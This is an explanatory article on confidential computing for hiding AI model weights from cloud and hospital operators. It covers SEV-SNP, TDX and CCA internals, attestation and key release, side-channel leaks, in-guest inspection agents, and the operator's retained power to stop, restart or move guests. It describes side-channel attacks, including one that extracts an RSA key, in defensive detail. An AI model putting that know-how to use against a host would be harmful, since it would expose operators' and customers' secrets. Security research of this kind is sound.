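# Operator control and confidential model weights on third-party hardware

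## What does an operator normally control, and what does confidential computing change?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for hiding a running program and its data from whoever operates the computer. Encryption already protects data stored on a disk ("at rest") and data crossing a network ("in transit"). Data that a processor is working on ("in use") is harder to protect, because ordinary processors compute on unencrypted values, which anyone in full control of the machine can read. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use by processing it inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is, roughly, a sealed region of a processor, and attestation is proof that the region really is sealed.

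AI companies often run their models on machines that belong to somebody else, and whoever operates a machine normally has wide control over everything on it. Confidential computing deliberately removes some of that control. The companies want this protection for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

### The operator's powers over an ordinary guest

Cloud companies usually rent out part of a computer. The host is the physical machine and the software its operator has installed on it. The operator may be a cloud company, a data-centre owner or a hospital with a server room. The hypervisor, part of the host's software, creates virtual machines and divides processor time and memory among them. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer, usually for someone other than the operator.

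Processor designers traditionally ranked software by privilege, and software at a higher rank could reach everything below it. The hypervisor sits above its guests, so the operator inherits a long list of powers. Chandramouli (2018), in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, written for the US standards agency NIST, counts most of them among the baseline functions of any hypervisor. For an ordinary guest, the operator can:

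- Read its memory. An earlier NIST guide, by Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman (2011), in *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies*, uses the name introspection for this. The hypervisor can watch a guest's memory, processes and network traffic while the guest runs. The guest's hard drive is often just a file on the host.
- Change its memory. An administrator who can read a guest's memory can normally write to it as well, and so alter the guest's data or the program itself.
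- Pause it. According to the manual for Ubuntu's *virsh*, a command-line tool for managing guests, a paused guest keeps its memory but gets no processor time.
- Snapshot it. The operator saves the state of the running guest to a file, including the contents of its memory.
- Restart it, either from the beginning or from an old snapshot, which puts the guest back into an earlier state.
- Move it to another machine, on some systems while it keeps running.
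- Destroy it.

Operators use most of these powers for routine work, so losing one would make that work harder. They move guests off a host before repairing it, or when it is overloaded. If an intruder has taken over a guest, the operator can suspend it, which stops the damage from spreading and preserves the complete contents of memory for investigators. Scarfone and colleagues note that this is much harder to do on a physical computer. They also recommend introspection because it keeps working after an intruder turns off the guest's own security software.

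The same tools can expose the customer. A snapshot may hold passwords that the guest never wrote to disk, and it is easier to steal than a hard drive. In *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, David Kaplan of the chipmaker AMD compares the customer to someone renting an apartment, who does not expect the landlord to go through the cupboards or put a camera in the bedroom. With ordinary guests, nothing in the hardware protects that privacy. A dishonest employee, a software bug or a stray crash dump (a copy of memory that a computer saves when it fails) could reveal the customer's data, often without the customer finding out.

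Older security advice did little for that tenant, because it addressed a different danger. Chandramouli assumed that everything inside a guest was untrusted and that the core of the hypervisor was trustworthy, so the main worry was a rogue guest that broke out and attacked its neighbours. Confidential computing also treats the host as a threat to the guest. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux documentation, includes a "potentially misbehaving host" among the attackers. A host can misbehave even if its operator is honest, because host software is large and has many holes, and an intruder who takes over a hypervisor gets every power listed above.

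### Why model weights sharpen the conflict

A model's weights currently have to be unencrypted in memory while it runs, and on an ordinary host the operator can read what is in memory. To produce an answer, the model combines the user's input with its weights in a long series of multiplications, and the processor needs the actual values of both. In theory, homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted data without decrypting it, could remove most of the risk that the operator poses to the model owner (the party that holds the rights to the weights). The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security firm Pattern Labs and the leading AI developer Anthropic, concludes that such methods are not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models require.

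*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would target the weights over anything else an AI company owns because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the model's calculations, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A thief who copies the weights once can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and nobody can recall the copy.

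RAND did see one advantage for the defender in the size of a frontier model's weights. They take up terabytes, and copying that much data is easier to notice or block than copying a short document. This helps most against an outsider who has to copy the weights out over a network, and much less against an operator whose own machines already hold them.

The operator is often a different company from the AI developer. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to have partnerships with all three big cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some customers, such as holders of patient records, will not send their data away and want the model brought to their own servers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* names theft of the weights by the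 infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. NVIDIA sells hardware meant to reduce that risk, so it has a reason to stress it. RAND, which sells no chips, put confidential computing on its list of urgent priorities for AI companies, but warned that it was harder to implement than the other items.

### Three parties and what each wants hidden

The data owner, whose prompts and documents the model processes, is a third party alongside the model owner and the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what each party wants, and NVIDIA adds a concern for the operator.

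| Party | What it brings | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights and architecture | To hide both from the operator and the data owner |
| Data owner | Prompts and documents | To hide these, and the model's answers, from the operator and the model owner |
| Operator | The machines | To assure the others that it cannot see their secrets, and to keep a guest's code from breaking into the host |

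A cloud operator that can prove it cannot read a customer's data may win customers who would otherwise stay away. But the operator also wants to keep malicious code off its hardware, and it has to host guests that might contain such code without being able to inspect them.

One organisation may fill two of these roles. A hospital that runs a licensed model in its own server room is both operator and data owner, so the model owner has to protect the weights from its own customer. A system can also hide the weights from the operator but not the prompts, or the prompts but not the weights. For example, if the user's encrypted connection ends at the operator's software and the prompt continues unencrypted, the operator can read every prompt even when the weights are hidden.

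### How a guest becomes confidential

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a processor whose memory and state the hardware hides from all software outside it, including the hypervisor. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or altering the data in use inside it and from altering the code running there. Each layer of a computer depends on the layers beneath it, so whoever controls a lower layer may be able to bypass protections in a higher one. Because the operator controls all the software beneath the guest, the protection has to be in hardware.

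Some TEEs enclose only part of a program, which usually means rewriting the program to fit. A confidential virtual machine is a guest that runs entirely inside a TEE. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Customers can generally move existing applications into such a guest without changing them, which partly explains why cloud companies have adopted it. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. The hypervisor still chooses which guest runs and how much memory each one gets, as Kaplan explains, but it can no longer see or modify the memory's contents.

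A customer far from the data centre has no direct way of knowing that any of this is switched on. An operator could rent out an ordinary guest and call it confidential. Two further devices deal with this. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings with which a guest was started. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and a change anywhere in the data produces a different fingerprint. Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that tells a remote party which measured code is running on which genuine chip. On AMD's processors the procedure runs roughly like this:

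1. The hypervisor loads the guest's starting code into memory. This code is not secret, so it must not contain weights or keys.
2. A small security controller on the chip, separate from the main processor cores, computes the measurement.
3. The guest starts, generates a fresh pair of cryptographic keys (a public one for locking messages and a private one for opening them), and asks the controller for a report.
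4. The controller puts the measurement, the version of the chip's internal software and a fingerprint of the guest's public key into the report, and signs it with a key unique to that chip.
5. The remote party checks the signature against certificates from AMD, then compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, the remote party can use the guest's public key to send it a secret that the operator cannot read on the way. For a model owner, that secret would be the key that decrypts the weights, a step known as key release.

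ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) why both checks in step 5 matter. The operator can inspect the right program if it runs outside a TEE, and the wrong program could send the secrets out even from inside a genuine TEE. A matching measurement is therefore useful to the remote party only to the extent that the party knows the code that was measured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code of the program that handles the weights. They also suggest a build process that gives every party the same file from the same source, so that each can confirm that the program it audited is the one the chip measured.

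Confidential computing moves trust from the operator to the manufacturer, which designs the chip, writes its internal software and vouches for its keys. Sources disagree about how much protection the customer gets in return. Kaplan concludes that the hardware ensures that a cloud provider cannot see or corrupt a customer's data, whether by accident or on purpose. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make an attack not worth the effort, and it grants that a government might judge that differently. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly bypassed these protections over about ten years, and that cloud companies often put their own start-up code into a confidential guest, where the customer cannot fully check it. It advises using the technology as an extra layer of defence, and not relying on it against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. ANSSI's position is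 more convincing, at least for anything as valuable as frontier weights, because the evidence for protection against an operator who stumbles on a customer's data is much stronger than the evidence for protection against one determined to get it.

Even where the hardware works exactly as designed, it affects only some of the powers on the list. The three properties of a TEE apply directly to reading and changing a guest's memory, but none of them guarantees that a guest will be allowed to run. Snapshots and moves are harder to classify because both involve copying memory that the operator is no longer supposed to read. Restarting also depends on whoever holds the keys, since a guest that has just started has no weights until someone sends it a key. Each power therefore needs to be examined separately to see whether the operator keeps it, loses it, or shares it with the key holder.

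## What can the operator still see inside a confidential guest?

If the chip works as designed, the operator cannot read or change a confidential guest's memory. The operator can still watch the guest from outside, because the hypervisor has to give it processor time, assign its memory and carry its network traffic. Researchers have used such observations to extract secret keys.

### How AMD's hardware hides a guest

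The first version of AMD's protection, SEV, encrypted a guest's memory. SEV-ES extended the encryption to its registers, the small slots inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. SEV-SNP, which reached customers in 2021, also prevents the hypervisor from tampering with the guest's memory.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes how the chip encrypts a guest's memory. When a guest starts, the chip's security controller generates a random key for it, so even two guests that boot from identical files have different keys. The key goes straight into the memory controller, the circuit that all data passes through between the processor and the memory chips, where software on the main processor cores cannot read it. The memory controller encrypts the guest's data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it as it returns.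 Every memory request carries an identification number for the guest that made it, and the memory controller uses this number to pick the key. Data inside the processor stays unencrypted because encrypting every cache access would be too slow.

Whenever the processor switches from the guest to the hypervisor, it saves the guest's registers to memory. Under the original SEV, it saved them unencrypted, so the hypervisor could read or alter them. With SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, the processor first encrypts them with the guest's key, and SEV-SNP also blocks the hypervisor from writing to the saved copy.

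A guest has to communicate with the outside world through memory that the operator can read. Processors manage memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, and the guest marks each of its pages as private or shared. The hypervisor cannot override this marking. Private pages are encrypted with the guest's key. The operator can read shared pages, which hold requests to the hypervisor and data on its way to or from a disk or network card. The guest therefore has to encrypt its network traffic and disk data before they reach a shared page.

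All this causes relatively little slowdown. In *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, AMD's Kaplan puts it at about 4% on a standard processor benchmark and 2% on two others.

### What happens to an attempted read and an attempted write

Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from damaging data it cannot read. It could overwrite a page with random bytes, or put back an old encrypted copy so that the guest uses out-of-date data. SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table, which has one 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page. Each entry records the page's owner and the guest address where the page belongs. Only special processor instructions and the security controller can change the table.

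Suppose that an administrator wants to read a private page that holds part of a model's weights:

1. The hypervisor assigned the page, so it knows where the page is, and it issues an ordinary read.
2. The processor lets the read go ahead without checking the reverse map table. AMD left this check out because the encryption already protects the contents.
3. The request does not carry the guest's identification number, so the memory controller does not apply the guest's key. The administrator gets encrypted bytes. On newer chips, a feature called ciphertext hiding can withhold even those.

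An attempt to overwrite the same page ends differently:

1. The hypervisor issues a write to the page.
2. The processor looks up the page in the reverse map table and finds that it belongs to the guest.
3. The processor raises a page fault, which is an error signal, and the write never takes place. Singh (2021), in *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP*, describes what follows on a Linux host: if an ordinary program attempted the write, Linux sends it a signal that normally ends it.

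The operator gains nothing by using a network card or disk to access the page instead, because the hardware checks device requests against the same table.

The administrator could also swap in a different page without altering the original. Page validation guards against this. Before a guest can use a new private page, the hypervisor must assign the page to one of the guest's addresses, and the guest must accept it with an instruction that only the guest can use. The hardware marks a page as not accepted each time the hypervisor assigns it, so if the hypervisor redirects an address to a substitute page, the guest's next access to that address fails with an error. Because the guest had already accepted a page there, the error indicates a swap, and the guest should shut down.

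This defence depends partly on the guest's own software. Asad and colleagues warn that a guest must never accept the same address twice, because the hypervisor could then switch between the original page and the substitute without the guest noticing. According to a white paper by AMD (2020), when a guest that follows this rule reads a private page, it either sees the value it last wrote there or gets an error.

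Intel's TDX serves the same purpose as AMD's version but differs mainly in who manages the memory. Schwarz and Rossow (2024) note in *00SEVen* that each of Intel's confidential guests, called trust domains, has its own encryption key and a protected area for saved registers, much as on AMD. AMD lets the hypervisor keep control of the tables that map a guest's memory, and the hardware checks the result against the reverse map table. Intel puts its own signed software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the guest, and the hypervisor has to go through this module to add private memory to a guest. A TDX customer therefore relies more on software that runs on the main processor cores.

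### The debug setting

SEV-SNP has one deliberate way around the encryption. The security controller offers commands that decrypt a guest's memory for the host, so that developers can inspect a guest that has crashed. These commands work only if the guest's policy, a short list of switches, allows debugging. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the guest owner (the party that sets up the guest) provides the policy at launch, and nobody can change it while the guest exists. The policy stays with the guest if it moves to another machine.

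Linux follows this rule. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, the decryption command for the older SEV versions returns an error if the policy forbids debugging. Lendacky's *KVM*, a change to Linux proposed in 2025, would let the host print a guest's saved registers after a failure, but only if the policy allows debugging.

The guest owner makes this choice, but the operator's software passes it to the chip. In Singh's example, the policy is an argument in the command the host uses to start the guest, so a dishonest operator could start the guest with debugging switched on. The hardware does not have to prevent this, because the chip includes the policy in the signed attestation report. A model owner who sees that debugging is on can refuse to send the key to the weights.

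This check depends on the policy being fixed at launch. Otherwise, the operator could start the guest with debugging off, wait for the key to arrive and then switch debugging on. The guest owner can also sign the expected measurement and policy in advance, and the security controller then stops the launch if either differs.

### What stays visible

The hypervisor needs a good deal of information just to run the machine. The operator can still observe the following:

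| What the operator can observe | Why it stays visible |
|---|---|
| Processor time | The hypervisor decides when the guest runs, and sees when and why control returns to the host |
| Memory size | The hypervisor assigns every page |
| Network traffic | It crosses the operator's equipment, which reveals its timing, volume and destination even if the guest encrypts the contents |
| Disk access | The host carries out the reads and writes, so it sees when they happen and how large they are |
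| Starting code and policy | The operator's software loads both |
| Page-access patterns | The hypervisor controls the page tables, which record which pages the guest has used |
| Performance counters, on chips without newer protections | The processor counts events such as branches and cache misses, and the host can read the totals |
| Changes in encrypted memory, where ciphertext hiding is off | The same data written to the same address always encrypts to the same bytes, so repeated values are recognisable |

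An observer can combine such signals to work out which program a guest is running, which is called fingerprinting. AMD's 2020 threat table lists tracking a guest through its page tables and performance counters. In the accompanying text, AMD acknowledges that the technology does not protect against fingerprinting, but argues that customers usually care more about their data than their code. For example, a company would mind someone reading its database much more than someone learning which version of the database software it uses.

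AMD's argument is weaker for AI models, because a model owner may want to keep the architecture secret as well as the weights. Watching a program run also often reveals more about its data than AMD assumes, because many programs take different paths depending on their data, and someone who can see the path can infer something about the data.

Security Boulevard's *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) describes how researchers at Graz University of Technology used performance counters to extract secrets from a SEV-SNP guest. They found that the guest exposed 228 counter events to the hypervisor. A malicious hypervisor could interrupt the guest after every instruction and read the counters each time. By comparing the readings with the program's code, the team could recover the outcome of any branch that depended on a secret. They extracted a complete 4096-bit RSA key, a type commonly used for signing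 and encryption, from a single signing operation in under eight minutes.

For an attack of this kind, the guest's keys are probably an easier target than the weights. A model performs largely the same multiplications whatever the values of its weights, so its execution path reveals little about them. An operator who stole the guest's private key, or the weight-decryption key it unlocks, could decrypt the weights without reading the guest's memory.

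AMD has since hidden part of this information from the operator. AMD's *Performance Counter Side Channel*, a response to the Graz team, confirmed that SEV-SNP did not protect the counters and announced a fix for chips based on its Zen 5 design. A later bulletin, AMD's *SNPeek*, lists ciphertext hiding as a protection on Zen 5, along with performance-counter virtualization, which separates a guest's counters from the host's. Newer chips can also let a network card or other device prove its identity to the guest and then exchange data directly with private memory. This keeps the data out of shared pages, but traffic that leaves the device still travels over the operator's network.

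These features are optional, and a customer cannot check all of them remotely. A guest's policy can require ciphertext hiding, and the attestation report shows whether it is active. According to Asad and colleagues, the report does not directly cover performance-counter virtualization. A model owner who wants that protection therefore needs another way to confirm that it is on.

The operator can see page-access patterns and timing even on the newest chips. AMD treats such leaks as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on secrets. This is practical for a small encryption library, but not for a whole guest with an operating system and much ordinary software.

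Guests protected by Intel's TDX leak information in similar ways. *TDXRay*, an AMD bulletin on a study of Intel's technology, describes how researchers tracked which memory TDX guests accessed, down to single 64-byte cache lines. SecurityWeek reports that Intel updated TDX to counter an earlier attack called TDXDown, which was disclosed along with a second flaw that let researchers recover signing keys.

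### What the operator loses in practice

The encryption that keeps administrators out of a confidential guest also disables several of the operator's tools. When an ordinary guest crashes, the operator's engineers can save its memory and look for the cause. With a confidential guest, the saved pages are encrypted and the registers are unreadable unless the guest owner allowed debugging. Software inside the guest can still produce a crash report, but the guest owner decides whether anyone else can read it.

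Introspection also stops working, as do malware scans from outside the guest. According to *RealmEye* (2026), Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed introspection in 2003. Schwarz and Rossow conclude that SEV-SNP rules it out from outside the guest, because it blocks memory inspection, register inspection and the injection of investigative code. The same goes for forensics after a break-in, because a copy of the guest's memory is of little use to an investigator without the key.

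Abuse also becomes harder to recognise. One common kind is renting machines with stolen payment details to mine cryptocurrency. The operator can search an ordinary guest's memory for mining software, but with a confidential guest it has to rely on outward signs, such as a processor that runs constantly at full load or connections to known mining servers. However, a legitimate customer running a long simulation produces the same load, and a miner can route its connections through a server that isn't known for mining. It is even harder to tell from such signs what somebody is using a hidden AI model for.

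Hiding performance counters from the operator creates a trade-off that the hardware cannot resolve. The counters help identify programs in general, so they could help an operator tell cryptocurrency mining from scientific computing. When a newer chip hides them to protect honest customers from a spying operator, it also removes a clue that an operator could use to detect abuse.

Confidential computing protects a guest from the host, but an intruder can still break in through a flaw in the guest's own software. Attestation does not help much because the measurement covers only what was loaded at the start, so a guest hijacked an hour later still has a valid measurement. The customer can install a scanner inside the guest, but an intruder who controls the operating system can switch it off or feed it false information.

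### Inspection by an agent inside the guest

Schwarz and Rossow designed *00SEVen* to restore inspection without giving the operator access to the guest. It places a small inspection program, or agent, inside the guest. SEV-SNP can divide a guest into four privilege levels, and the agent runs at the highest, where it can read all of the guest's memory and saved registers. The guest's operating system runs at a lower level, and the hardware stops it from reading or altering the agent, so an intruder who takes over the operating system cannot tamper with the scan.

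A scan works roughly as follows:

1. The guest owner connects to the agent over an encrypted channel. The hypervisor forwards the messages but cannot read them.
2. The guest owner checks an attestation report, which shows that the agent is genuine and runs at the highest level.
3. The agent asks the hypervisor to pause the guest's operating system. It then changes a setting in the operating system's saved registers so that the processor will not resume it, even if the hypervisor tries.
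4. The guest owner's software requests particular pieces of memory, for example the list of running programs, and searches them for signs of an intrusion.
5. The agent undoes the change and asks the hypervisor to resume the operating system. If the scan found something, the guest owner can leave it paused and investigate further.

The agent can also watch chosen memory pages and raise an alarm when the operating system tries to write to them. This can catch a rootkit (malware that hides in the core of an operating system) while it installs itself. Schwarz and Rossow adapted four public Linux rootkits for their test guest and wrote checks that detected each one in under 0.3 seconds.

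On average, ten typical checks took longer than they did with a standard inspection tool on an ordinary guest: about 7% longer when the guest owner's software ran on the same server, and 20% longer when it ran on another machine in the same local network. Even over the network, each check took between 69 and 204 milliseconds. The agent does not slow the guest down between scans. It reserves 256 megabytes of memory by default but needs only around 10.

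Watching pages is much slower. Each intercepted write took about 740 to 760 microseconds with the software on the same server, compared with 13 microseconds for the standard tool. Over the network, it took up to 45 milliseconds. Schwarz and Rossow therefore recommend it only for a few critical pages that the operating system rarely needs to change.

These results come from a research prototype that supports only Linux guests, and other manufacturers' chips would need a different design. Schwarz and Rossow expected Intel's planned support for dividing a trust domain into nested guests to provide a suitable basis. They also thought their ideas could carry over to CCA, Arm's version of confidential computing. *RealmEye* argues that the existing design cannot be moved directly to CCA, which has no counterpart to AMD's privilege levels, and proposes a separate inspection system for Arm. Some other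 designs put the scanning software in a second confidential guest, which gets the memory it needs from an agent in the first.

In *00SEVen*, the guest owner decides whether to include the inspection agent at launch. The agent accepts commands only from someone who holds the owner's certificate, and it returns results only to the owner. The operator must also cooperate, because the system needs a modified hypervisor that gives the agent processor time. An operator can refuse to run the agent or delay it. An operator working with an intruder inside the guest could use the delay to warn the intruder to remove the evidence. Schwarz and Rossow exclude such collusion from their security guarantees, although they point out that long delays would look suspicious.

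The operator therefore does not regain its old power. It could ask customers to share their scan results, or require them to accept an agent that reports to the operator as a condition of renting the machine. Schwarz and Rossow did not build such an agent, and a model owner would have good reason to be wary of one, because an agent that can read all of a guest's memory can also read the weights. The model owner would first need to examine the agent's code and make sure that it could send out only scan results.

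## Can the operator still stop, restart or move a confidential guest?

The operator can switch off a confidential guest at any time, even without being able to see inside it. The hardware blocks much else that a hostile host might try, but the chip designers deliberately left this ability with the operator. Restarting a guest or moving it to another machine is less simple, because a guest is of little use without its memory and keys, and the operator can read neither.

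According to AMD's 2020 white paper, every version of SEV guarantees availability for the host, meaning that the host can run and keep running. The hypervisor can always regain control of the processor, and it can end a guest at any time without the guest's permission. No version guarantees availability for the guest, because a malicious hypervisor can prevent it from ever running.

The host has priority over its guests because a server usually runs many of them, and any one may contain a bug that sends it into an endless loop. If the hardware let a confidential guest keep the processor, one faulty program could freeze the machine for every other customer, and the operator could not look inside the guest to find out why.

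### How a host stops a guest it cannot read

On AMD's chips, the hypervisor can go as far as it needs to through roughly these steps:

1. A hardware timer interrupts the guest. The processor saves the guest's registers in encrypted form and returns control to the hypervisor. The guest cannot prevent this.
2. The hypervisor does not resume the guest. A guest runs only in the stretches of time that the hypervisor gives it, so it stays frozen. Its memory remains in place, and the hypervisor can resume it a minute or a week later.
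3. The hypervisor tells the chip's security controller to end the guest, and the controller discards the guest's memory key.
4. The hypervisor takes back the guest's memory pages and assigns them to somebody else.

Nobody can recover the contents of the guest's memory once the key is gone, even if the operator kept a copy of every encrypted byte.

Intel states in its white paper on TDX, and repeats in its security specification for guest software, that protecting a guest from denial of service by the hypervisor is not one of its objectives. The hypervisor has to use the TDX module, Intel's own signed software, to create, schedule or delete a guest. Google's cloud division reviewed the module's code with Intel, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains that TDX can't guarantee service because the host can deny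 the module itself the resources it needs. A TDX guest also stops if it reads damaged memory. The chip stores a short check code with each block of memory, and if the guest reads a block that no longer matches its code, the chip ends that guest and leaves the others running.

Arm's CCA works in much the same way. The hypervisor can always stop running a confidential guest and take back its memory, according to *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Arm and Columbia University. Arm's firmware fills the memory with zeros before returning it, so the operator can't read what the guest stored there. If the guest later tries to use a page that the hypervisor has taken, the firmware stops the guest from running any further. Arm's reference firmware, published by the TrustedFirmware project, also lets the hypervisor decide which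 guest runs and how much memory it gets.

Li and colleagues also used a proof-checking program to prove that an early version of this firmware keeps a guest's data secret and unaltered even if the hypervisor controls all the machine's resources. An operator therefore doesn't need to be able to read a guest to stop it. *Sanctorum* (2018), a design for enclaves (small TEEs that each hold a single program), also lets the operating system destroy an enclave without learning anything from doing so.

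The Linux threat model by Reshetova and Bilbao covers guests on both AMD and Intel chips. It leaves denial of service by the host out of scope because the host keeps full control of the guest's processor time, memory and network bandwidth. The operator can therefore stop an AI service in a milder way by cutting its network connection, which leaves the model running but unable to receive prompts or send answers.

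### Hard stop and orderly shutdown

Operators can turn off a confidential guest in the same two ways as an ordinary one. In an orderly shutdown, the hypervisor sends the guest a signal like the one from a computer's power button. The guest's operating system then closes its programs, writes unsaved data to disk and turns itself off. But the guest can fail to respond, for example because it has crashed or an intruder controls it. A hard stop takes effect immediately, whether or not the guest responds.

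The data lost in a hard stop depends on what the guest was doing. A guest that answers prompts with a finished model loses the answers in progress and any conversations held only in memory. The weights are not lost, because the guest was working from a copy and the encrypted original is still in storage. A guest that was training a model loses all progress since it last saved the weights.

A hard stop also destroys evidence. The operator could not read the guest's memory even before the stop. Once the key is gone, the guest owner cannot read it for investigators either, and may not have saved a copy. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* notes that SEV-SNP guests do not support kdump, the Linux feature that saves memory after a crash, and refers customers to the guest's console logs.

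An orderly shutdown preserves more, but it warns whoever controls the guest. An intruder could use the delay to delete logs or send data out. If the operator suspects a break-in, pausing the guest is often better, because it gives no warning and keeps the memory key in place. The operator can then contact the guest owner before deciding whether to destroy the guest. The paused guest still takes up memory that the operator could rent to someone else.

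A guest may be unable to measure how long it was paused. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that a host can give a guest a false time, so a guest that relies on the host's clock could resume after a week as if only a few seconds had passed. This matters if the guest holds a permission that is supposed to expire.

### Could the operator keep control without the power to deny service?

In January 2023, developers on the Linux kernel mailing list argued about whether the operator's power to stop a guest was a choice or a limitation of the hardware, after Elena Reshetova of Intel had sent the list a threat model for confidential guests. Bilbao (2023), replying from AMD in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, quotes the main exchange.

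Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, a company that sells Linux software, thought that cloud companies needed to control how much of a machine each guest used, but did not need the power to cut a guest off completely. In Tsirkin's view, current hardware could not give them that control without also letting them cut guests off. Tsirkin also pointed out that for many users, an outage is a bigger problem than a leak.

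Reshetova replied that chip makers had left out availability by design. Reshetova knew of no cloud company that would accept hardware that took control of its infrastructure and left it unable to balance loads or enforce limits, so nobody made such hardware. Chip makers could add a guarantee of availability if customers required one, but a cloud company needs to control its resources, which means being able to deny them. Bilbao was less ready to rule out a guarantee, saying that a client would certainly like one and that it might be good for business.

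Tsirkin's distinction makes sense if the guarantee is limited. Setting a maximum on what a guest may use is different from guaranteeing it a minimum that the host cannot reduce. Hardware could in principle enforce a minimum, say a tenth of one processor's time for the next hour, and leave the operator free to allocate everything else. But during that hour, the operator could not use software to stop a guest that was attacking other computers, or to clear the machine for an urgent repair. Reshetova is therefore right that any real guarantee to the guest takes some control away from the operator, and cloud companies have had little reason to give it up.

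### Enclaves with guaranteed running time

Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021) designed Aion to provide such guarantees on embedded processors, the simple chips inside machines and sensors. These devices often control something physical, so a program that runs too late can be as dangerous as one that gives the wrong answer.

Aion moves scheduling from the ordinary operating system to a small scheduler that runs inside an enclave. As in other TEEs, the hardware keeps each enclave's data secret and unaltered. Because the operating system cannot change the scheduler, it cannot stop the scheduler from giving a protected program its turn. A program can request to run without interruption, but only for a limited time, so no program can take over the processor.

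The scheduler can guarantee strict deadlines for a limited number of protected programs. Alder and colleagues built a prototype on a lightweight processor with a TEE. Its protected programs kept making progress and responded to interrupts within a predictable time, even when an attacker could run any code on the device. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) describes how such guarantees ensure that an enclave can run at regular intervals and react within a set time if an expected message fails to arrive. For example, a controller could switch a machine to a safe state when a sensor stops sending messages.

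*Ringmaster* (Habeeb, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system for devices that run time-sensitive programs alongside a full operating system. An intruder who takes over the operating system could cause physical damage by denying service to such a program. Earlier designs protected these programs by isolating them completely, which also cut them off from useful operating-system services. Ringmaster lets enclaves on Arm's TrustZone, an older kind of TEE, use these services and keep running if the operating system withholds them.

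An operator whose servers worked like this could no longer stop a protected guest through software. It could still cut the power, since Aion's guarantee covers hostile code but not physical disconnection. The confidential virtual machines from AMD, Intel and Arm offer no such guarantee, and extending Aion to them would be difficult because a protected scheduler would have to manage many processor cores, large amounts of memory and network equipment for guests from competing customers.

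The interests also differ between a car and a data centre. A car's owner wants its braking software to keep running, so a guarantee that an intruder can't stop it serves the owner. In a data centre, the same guarantee would prevent the legitimate operator from shutting the guest down. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), an essay by one of Aion's designers, asks for whom such systems sustain a service and whether they could harm others. It argues that showing a system does some good is easy, but showing that it does no harm takes a structured safety argument. A guest that nobody can stop remotely would need a strong argument of that kind.

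### Restarting a guest and saving its memory

The operator can restart a confidential guest from the beginning at any time, but it can't restore the AI service alone, because the guest has to obtain the key to the weights again.

The operator cannot restart a confidential guest from an ordinary snapshot. If the operator copies an AMD guest's encrypted memory to disk, destroys the guest and loads the copy into a new one, the data decrypts to nonsense because the new guest has a different key. Even with the right key, each byte would have to return to the same physical address, because AMD's encryption also depends on the address. An Intel host may not get encrypted bytes to save, because the memory controller is designed to return a fixed pattern when outside software tries to read a guest's private memory.

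Saving a guest properly requires the chip's help. AMD's security controller can export pages to disk, a process called swapping. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, explain that it protects the exported pages with a separate offline encryption key. Swapping works like this:

1. The hypervisor asks the controller to export a page.
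2. The controller encrypts the page with the offline key and computes an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any later change.
3. The controller records the tag and the page's guest address in a metadata page, which the hypervisor cannot write to.
4. When the hypervisor brings the page back, the controller checks the tag and returns the page to the same guest address.

The operator can write metadata pages to disk in the same way, so it can save an entire guest. It can keep or delete the saved guest but cannot read it.

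A cloud company might not let customers save a guest's memory and resume from it later, even if the chip supports this. Hibernation, a common use of saved memory, stops a guest, frees its processor and memory, and later resumes it where it left off. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, hibernates ordinary guests by writing the contents of memory to the guest's encrypted main disk, according to its *Prerequisites for EC2 instance hibernation*. The documentation for AWS in China lists hibernation as unsupported for SEV-SNP guests.

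### Moving a guest to another machine

The hypervisors on the two machines can move an ordinary guest by themselves. The old host copies the guest's memory to the new one, and in a live migration the guest keeps running during most of the copying. A confidential guest's memory has to get from one chip to another without either host being able to read it. The move also requires checking that the destination is a genuine, up-to-date TEE, because an operator could otherwise extract a guest's secrets by moving it to an unprotected machine.

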